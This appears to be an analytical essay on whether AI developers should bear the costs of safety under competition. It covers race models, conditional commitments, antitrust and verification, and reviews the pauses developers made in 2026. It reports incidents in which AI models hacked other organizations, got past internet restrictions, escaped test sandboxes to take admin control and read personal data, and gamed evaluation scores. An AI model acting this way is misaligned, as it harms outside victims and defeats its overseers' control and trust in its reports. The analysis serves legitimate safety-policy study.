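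Early safety work looks much more expensive when a developer counts the cost over a short period. One policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* devotes a year to safety research and then follows the normal development path a year late, using all spare computation for safety. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan estimates. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but all of the value they would have received in the first two. A company that had to show a profit within two years couldn't adopt this policy, even if its five-year return were good.

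The five-year figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that full service resumes after the 30 months and that computation keeps growing. Both papers assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts, and they treat rivals only as a limit on how late a developer may be. They estimate a benefit to society but not when the developer recovers its own money. Their most useful advice is to start early on work that will probably carry over to later models, such as security and monitoring, and to leave work specific to one model until that model exists.

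### Whether safety research will become cheaper

AI may lower F itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that correct ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared the results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

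An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A full search by five agents would therefore cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. But the $4 covers only the fees for running Claude. Anthropic's earlier experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour including model training, or $18,000 for 800 agent-hours.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while each researcher submitted an idea without testing it. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals averaged 20 percent. The agents' method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

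The experiment closest to commercial practice used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of test that produced the score, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They showed that F can fall for this kind of work, but q is still unknown.

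Checking the results may limit the saving. If half of a project's cost is human evaluation, making everything else free only halves F. Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Evaluators also have to watch for cheating by the agents, which Chen's team caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

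Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that evaluation could fail altogether, because much alignment work has no clear test of success and people judge it badly. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots. If three studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a danger, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases if they are independent, but once in ten if they share the same flaw. A developer that wrongly treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if each study was sound by itself.

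This objection applies much less to the failures Chen's team chose, because benchmarks for them already existed. But the team has a related worry that some harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

The prospect of cheaper research is often a weak reason for developers to wait. Waiting a year makes financial sense only if the price of the research will fall by more than the method would have earned or saved in that year. In the filter example, even if the research became free within that year, waiting would save $500 million and lose about $2.3 billion. Waiting is more reasonable for an expensive project with a small immediate benefit, as long as no dangerous model depends on the project in the meantime.

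## Does competition defeat the case for paying?

Competition defeats the case for a developer making large sacrifices for safety on its own only when a rival is close behind, more dangerous and certain to carry on. Otherwise, the developer can usually give up part of its lead and still reduce the total risk. It also gives up much less by adopting a safeguard if its rivals have to adopt it too.

### A race between two developers

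Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, each expects half the prize. If only one goes fast, it expects 80 and the careful one expects 20. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent, plus 5 percentage points for each developer that goes fast, and each developer loses D if a disaster happens. The table shows what one developer can expect when D is 200.

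| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 48 | 8 |
| Developer is fast | 68 | 28 |

For example, if D is 200, a developer that goes fast alone expects 80 − 0.06 × 200 = 68. Whatever the rival does, going fast gains 30 of the prize and adds 0.05 × D to the expected loss, so both race unless D is more than 600. When both race at a D of 200, each expects 28, but each would expect 48 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

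A D of 600 is six times the prize. A company can't lose more than it has, and if most of its value is its chance of winning, its D is below 100, so fear of ruin won't stop the race. The table also leaves out harm to outsiders. If a disaster also did 100,000 worth of harm to the public, neither developer would change its choice, even though racing would add an expected loss of 10,000 to decide who gets a prize of 100.

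How much a developer loses by being careful matters as much as D. If one developer went fast and expected only 60, while its careful rival expected 40, a developer would gain 10 by going fast, and both would be careful once D passed 200.

### What makes developers race harder

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. Safety is a number from 0 to 1, the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own. If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety is

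$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With full enmity, a lead of 0.1 gives only a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Cutting enmity to 0.2 raises that chance to 50 percent, as would a lead five times as large. The model also suggests that teams take more risk when they know how capable everyone is. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very intense races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

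That later finding appears in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, who ask whether more expensive computing power would make a race safer. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer's performance, the likelier it is to win, and a disaster costs everyone. The odds of avoiding a disaster, s, depend on performance, p:

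$$s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta} \qquad\qquad p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

X_s and X_p are the computing power used for safety and performance, α and β measure how effective each use is, and A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. Jensen and colleagues solved the game numerically and found that a higher price makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

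Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, which means a 10 percent risk. If θ is 2, the doubling lowers the odds to 6.4 to 1 and raises the risk to 13.6 percent, so raising the price of computing would make developers safer. If θ is 0.5, the doubling reduces the risk to 8.5 percent, and a tax on AI chips would make developers less safe unless the government spent the revenue well.

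A very large subsidy to one developer also makes this race safe, because nobody else can compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk, and so can helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. This is a problem for any company that justifies its speed by being a little more careful than the others.

 

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result. Its model assumes that the race is already under way, that the first developer to deploy takes nearly everything, and that a disaster harms both developers equally. Let V be the prize, p the chance that the first deployment causes a disaster, and D each developer's loss in a disaster. In a simplified version, deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −pD. The difference is (1 − p)V, so the decision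 doesn't depend on D. With a prize of 100, a 10 percent risk and a D of 2,000, deploying first is worth −110 and letting the rival go first is worth −200, so the developer deploys even though it expects to lose. The paper calls such cases the "suicide region", which grows as D grows.

D drops out only because the disaster is equally likely whichever developer deploys. In the two-developer game, going fast adds to the risk, so a large enough D still stops the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work the paper discusses, likewise found that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Much therefore depends on whether a rival would deploy anyway and with the same risk.

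The paper suggests two remedies. Making a developer liable for 2D would close the suicide region, but no company could pay that much after a catastrophe. The winner could instead share the prize, which works the same way as the 60–40 split above.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research's share is fixed at 5 percent. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three.

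A developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough accumulated risk (the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe). For a racing developer, the smallest acceptable reduction is

$$Nr + b(N-1)w$$

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and b is how much a month's head start improves the odds against a rival, about 7.5 percent. The prize's share of the industry's total value, w, is assumed to be one half. With three developers, the formula gives a required reduction of 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A rule that bound all three would require a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because no developer would fall behind the others by waiting.

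| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
| One of three restrains itself | 0.06%, and 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

One developer's restraint still lowers the risk by 18 points, though this is only 27 percent of the reduction the unlimited common rule would achieve. But the developer gives up most of its chance of winning, which by Gan's formulas falls from one in three to about 1 percent. If it cuts capability research only to 10 percent, it keeps about a one in five chance, and the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent.

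These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent risk comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose b so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Starting from a 25 percent risk, the unlimited common rule would reduce the risk by about 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers, which would change how much a developer loses by slowing down.

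Rivals slow down in this example, but they might not in other cases. Gan finds that rivals respond to small acts of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small.

### The argument from less careful rivals

A developer that slows down may lose its lead to a company or state that takes less care. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses alone could lose its leading position and be set back by years without making anyone safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

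The strength of this argument depends on how much more dangerous the rival's AI would be. Suppose only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a careful developer has an even chance of winning. A safeguard would lower the risk from the developer's AI from 5 to 3 percent but slow the developer down. The table shows how much of its chance of winning the developer could give up before the total risk became higher than it would be without the safeguard.

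| Risk if the rival wins | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50 points (all of it) |
| 10% | 14 points |
| 20% | 5.9 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

If the rival is just as careful as the developer was without the safeguard, the developer should install it even if it loses its lead. If the rival is ten times as dangerous, losing even a little of that lead outweighs the safeguard's benefit. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore say which rival it means and how much more dangerous it thinks that rival is.

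The argument is also weaker when a developer can cause a disaster without winning the race. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face, so better containment would have prevented that harm whichever company was ahead.

### How much of a lead a delay uses up

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size, but half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to refuse such a delay, though competition with a close American rival may be a good one.

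A lead can also last longer than its length suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns partly from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. When both have been moving at a constant speed, the time the follower needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If the two are equal, a six-month lead lasts about 8.3 months. If copying supplies four-fifths of the progress, it lasts about 12.

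Gan uses the AI Futures Project's proposed 12-month figure to calculate how much the follower copies, so the model is not independent evidence for that figure. On that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent if both countries pause. But Gan assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, pausing achieves far less.

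A leader with a year to spare can thus achieve a lot alone, while one of several evenly matched companies can't. The leader also doesn't have to stop completely. In Gan's model, it stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, and keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power.

### Whether rivals follow

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, Freedom Bunker reports. Hassabis's public agreement evidently didn't commit Google to a slower release schedule.

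OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That measure requires a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay. A developer can reasonably hope that rivals will copy safeguards that require small sacrifices, but it shouldn't count on them to copy one that requires a large sacrifice without some agreement or law.

### Influence from second place

Amodei's "race to the top", in which competition for staff and customers spreads good safety practices, is another reason to protect a lead. He writes that it works better for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

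Responding to that concession on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others both to race towards superintelligence and to be safer. If it can encourage safety from second place, and its safety standards are still far too low, he thinks encouraging both is not worthwhile.

The concession also weakens the case for skipping a safeguard to stay first. A company a few weeks behind can still publish research, attract good staff and advise legislators. It probably loses much more influence if it falls a generation behind, because people can then learn less about the newest risks from studying its models. Protecting its influence is therefore a better reason to limit a very long delay than to refuse a short one. A company that never gives up any of its lead also can't show rivals much about how to accept a large safety cost.

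### When everyone makes the same argument

Each developer can believe that the world would be safer if it won the race. If three developers believe this about themselves, at least two are wrong, but all three race. Governments can reason the same way about each other. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped between stopping, which would let "less conscientious people take their place", and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

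The argument also has no natural limit. If a rival would run a 20 percent risk of disaster, the argument seems to justify a developer running a 19 percent risk. A developer could use it to justify dropping one safeguard after another until it was no more careful than the rival it feared. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know. A limit on acceptable risk, set in advance and checked by outsiders, would make Anthropic's promise more credible.

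### Paying if rivals pay

A conditional commitment is a promise to bear a safety cost only if named rivals do the same. In the two-developer game, it replaces the choice between 48 and 68 with a choice between 48, if both are careful, and 28, if both race. A selfish developer would accept that offer as long as D was above zero.

A developer would still gain by agreeing to go slow and then secretly going fast. Suppose the rival has a chance q of discovering this in time to speed up too. If D is 200, cheating is worth 68(1 − q) + 28q, compared with 48 for keeping the agreement. Cheating has no advantage once q reaches one half, so even imperfect inspection can sustain the agreement.

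Companies could start with commitments that need little trust. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that each company publish its important decisions and who has the power to make them. A company can do this alone because it doesn't have to slow down or reveal anything about its models' capabilities. Publishing this won't slow a race by itself, but it makes a later promise easier to check.

Common safety standards help too, though they may not affect speed. The White House accord requires outside audits but doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI. In Gan's three-developer model, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The developers respond by moving more computing power into capability research, which offsets part of the gain. Under a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent with the same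 safety share.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the others depended on rivals or governments. Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment.

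In November he proposed a law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company
- a waiting period before a powerful new model helps to build its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

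He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. During the wait, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to make later models more capable, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

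Waiting hurts a developer's competitive position much less when the law makes its rivals wait too. Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and its rival finishes a similar one on day 60. If only the leader waits, voluntarily, for 90 days before using its model for research, it starts 30 days after the rival. If the law makes both wait 90 days, they start on days 90 and 150, and the leader keeps its 60-day advantage.

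The law would need careful definitions. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so that no model is "much more capable" than the one before it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and a similar exemption in law could become a loophole. Work that makes a model follow instructions better often also makes it more useful.

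The wait would also cover only American developers unless other countries adopted it. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of a six-to-12-month lead over China, and repeated waits could use up more. Other critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Congress may be more willing to act after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But President Trump could veto a bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out, and in September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". A developer deciding today therefore can't assume that the law will soon bind its rivals.

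### The antitrust obstacle

Rival companies that agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. It lets courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting, but a promise to develop models more slowly may not qualify.

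A safety motive may not be a legal defense for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, holding that arguments that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress. AI developers would face a similar problem if they argued that competition made their models unsafe.

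Even a public offer to delay if others do could look like an invitation to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission has challenged such invitations in other industries. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on pace.

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from delaying a model on its own, and companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that binds them all. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to seek a waiver or legislation, but a poor excuse for refusing a safeguard that a company could afford alone.

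### Checking that rivals keep their word

An agreement on speed is hard to verify because much of the relevant work happens inside companies. Outside evaluators could confirm that a developer had kept to a waiting period, and they could do so without passing its secrets to rivals. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz says that such access has fallen short of the original promise because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

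Countries would need more extensive checks. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would have inspectors count chips, audit data centers and allow training only in audited facilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how good such monitoring must be, using an example in which each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond. A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5.

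Deterring a selfish country is easier than guaranteeing safety. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

Monitoring also has to get faster as a pause continues, because computing power keeps growing and a follower that secretly restarts can catch up sooner. In Gan's example, the time this takes falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. After month 18.9, detecting cheating quickly enough costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes agreement impossible from the start.

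The figures in months depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the mechanism is plausible. This mechanism is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. It also matters for evenly matched competitors. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American developers are often this close, so occasional audits would probably be too slow.

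### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepts a restriction, then asks governments to impose it on competitors, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders.

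The merit of a safety rule depends on whether it reduces danger and whether a new company can still compete under it, not on whether existing companies benefit. In the two-developer game, a rule that makes both developers careful raises each one's payoff from 28 to 48. Selfish companies would support the rule for that gain, even though it also protects the public, but they would support a cartel for the same reason.

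Paying evaluators could be a serious burden for newcomers. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. That $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would ruin most start-ups, even if a smaller company would need less work. The article also questions the evaluators' independence, because the evaluator METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

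This objection applies less to a waiting period. The wait would apply to models that advance the frontier, so a newcomer could catch up without waiting but would have to wait once it tried to overtake the leaders. Legislators could reduce the burden further by basing duties on a model's capabilities and charging large developers a fee to pay for evaluations at small ones. If a public agency chose the evaluators, it would also be harder for an established company to pick a friendly one.

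## What have developers done when safety became expensive?

In 2026 the leading developers usually held back one model or one kind of training while they kept selling everything else. Most did so after one of their own models broke into another organization's systems. The main exception is Anthropic, which kept its Mythos models from the public between February and June without any such incident. But that February it also dropped a promise that could have forced it to make such sacrifices.

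### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for deciding which safeguards its models need, in 2023. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

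Suppose a model fails its safety tests while the nearest rival is two months behind. Anthropic's old policy required it to stop, but the new one requires this only if two months counts as a significant lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could often argue that its lead was too small. The new policy therefore lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

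The usual argument against pausing is that it may let a rival take the lead. This holds only if the rival is more dangerous, but Anthropic's condition depends on how close the rival is, not how careful it is. OpenAI chose a better condition, one that takes the rival's safeguards into account. Its revised Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

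No incident or law forced Anthropic's change. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their published frameworks, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law, so the law probably didn't hold the company to its old pledge. Anyone can compare the two versions of the policy, which makes this retreat easier to verify than most of the sacrifices that came after it.

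### The hold on Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was skilled at hacking. In *Claude Mythos*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz explained that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

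According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei told Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on October 21 that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

He gave no dollar figure, but a rough estimate is possible. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion from April to June, and its reported growth rate implies about $4.7 billion for the previous three months. If Mythos would have added 20 percent to revenue, as in the earlier example of a delayed model, a four-month hold cost about $2.2 billion. Ordinary testing would have taken some of those months anyway. If it would have lasted until April, when Anthropic announced the model, the hold cost about $1.5 billion. The loss would be smaller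 still if the company lacked the chips to serve many more customers.

The hold gave defenders limited time to prepare. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the ability itself. The value of restricting Mythos therefore depended on how many flaws the partners fixed in that time.

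Anthropic also didn't keep Mythos entirely under control. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says an unauthorized group gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. When the company ended the hold in June, the US government almost immediately ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Officials feared jailbreaks and evidently thought the four-month hold hadn't been enough.

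Outsiders could check the danger better than the cost. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word about the danger in April because the company had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and was working with large technology and security firms, so a false claim would soon have backfired. This evidence could not show when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

The Mythos decision was one of nine that Amodei listed as commercially costly but good for safety. Others included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its refusal to serve companies under Chinese control, and its strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes mention when they compete for its customers. In September, Anthropic had promised customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions far less often. That may reflect more accurate filters, but it also means that one of the safeguards he listed was becoming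 less costly to the company when he wrote.

OpenAI later limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, which was the closest a rival came to imitating Anthropic. OpenAI had its own reasons by then, so Anthropic deserves little credit for the decision.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI started to slow down after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own policy. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). So both the incident and a capability threshold played a part in the decision.

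The company announced on August 18 that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. The first customers received Astra less than a week later, on September 3.

The repairs soon proved incomplete. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

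Journalists disagreed about what prompted this second pause. Lotz also attributed it to a model that gained unauthorized internet access, while the Associated Press tied it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The company appears to have acted quickly if it paused within days of a new breach, but to have waited if it paused in September because of the summer's incidents.

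A week after the breach, news outlets reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU says OpenAI described the problem as balancing the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

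Withholding a finished model can be very expensive, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it withheld a better version, so it lost only the extra revenue that version would have brought in. It could also fix the withheld model and release it later. The decision is still good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, because the model already had a release date.

OpenAI's rivals went ahead with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September breach, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

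Outsiders learned a lot about the July break-in because the victim had detected it independently, about a week before OpenAI took responsibility. They had no independent source for the pauses. A company can pause one kind of training and use the same chips for another without anyone outside noticing.

### Meta and Google

Meta's case is the least documented. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security. He used it to suggest that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since a company could make such decisions alone. His argument is fair if the delay was long and Meta would do it again, but it is weak without details of how long the delay lasted, what it cost or what Meta fixed.

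This delay also followed an incident. According to KTVU's chronology, Meta disclosed on August 5 that a Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a configuration error that had let the model reach the internet. The incident may have led to the delay, but Zuckerberg's reported remarks don't establish a connection.

On September 18, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the hacks. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Twelve days after the disclosure, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

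A developer gives up much less with a limited first release than with a long delay, because it can still test demand and charge its early customers. A company short of computing power might also limit a release, so doing so is ambiguous evidence of caution. Google's later launches make a large sacrifice unlikely. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released the last of that autumn's four Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18, and that Google claims it ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI. Of the companies described here, Google gave the least public indication that it saw such signs as a reason to slow down.

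### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

Anthropic had already paused some work in the summer. *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, NDTV's syndicated account of the company's October prospectus, describes four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. One early model, given an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of someone else's system, where it changed settings and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

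The measures that Amodei announced on November 30 went further:

- Pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.
- General release of new frontier models would wait until Anthropic had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- Employees could make only limited use of one frontier model while the company tested it and strengthened its monitoring.
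- After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable.

The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hadn't yet begun to train, while the hold on releases has no fixed length. Some reports merged the two into a six-week delay of a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the existing classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The hold had pushed back some launches, though he didn't name them.

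Amodei presented the training delay as voluntary, and no law required it. The Associated Press reported that no particular incident or concern had caused it and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In his September essay, he had argued more generally that capabilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing catastrophic risks to keep up.

The announcement was also a change of direction. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. On his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only with the whole industry. A month later, the company described a delay that didn't depend on anyone else, which it had already disclosed in the same prospectus.

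#### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are so closely matched. On that view, a company that delays by six weeks could lose its lead and the customers who want the best model.

The financial cost would come later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale. If that were six months after the third quarter, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent a quarter until then, revenue would reach about $2.7 billion a week. If the new model added 20 percent to that, the six-week delay would cost $3.3 billion, about twice as much as at the third-quarter rate.

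Anthropic can avoid part of this loss. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note to the essay in which Amodei says smaller-scale research has continued. He expects this to recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. If it recovered half, the cost would fall to about $1.6 billion.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the 42-day delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6 percent of its length. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) attributes this to research continuing during the delay. Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect.

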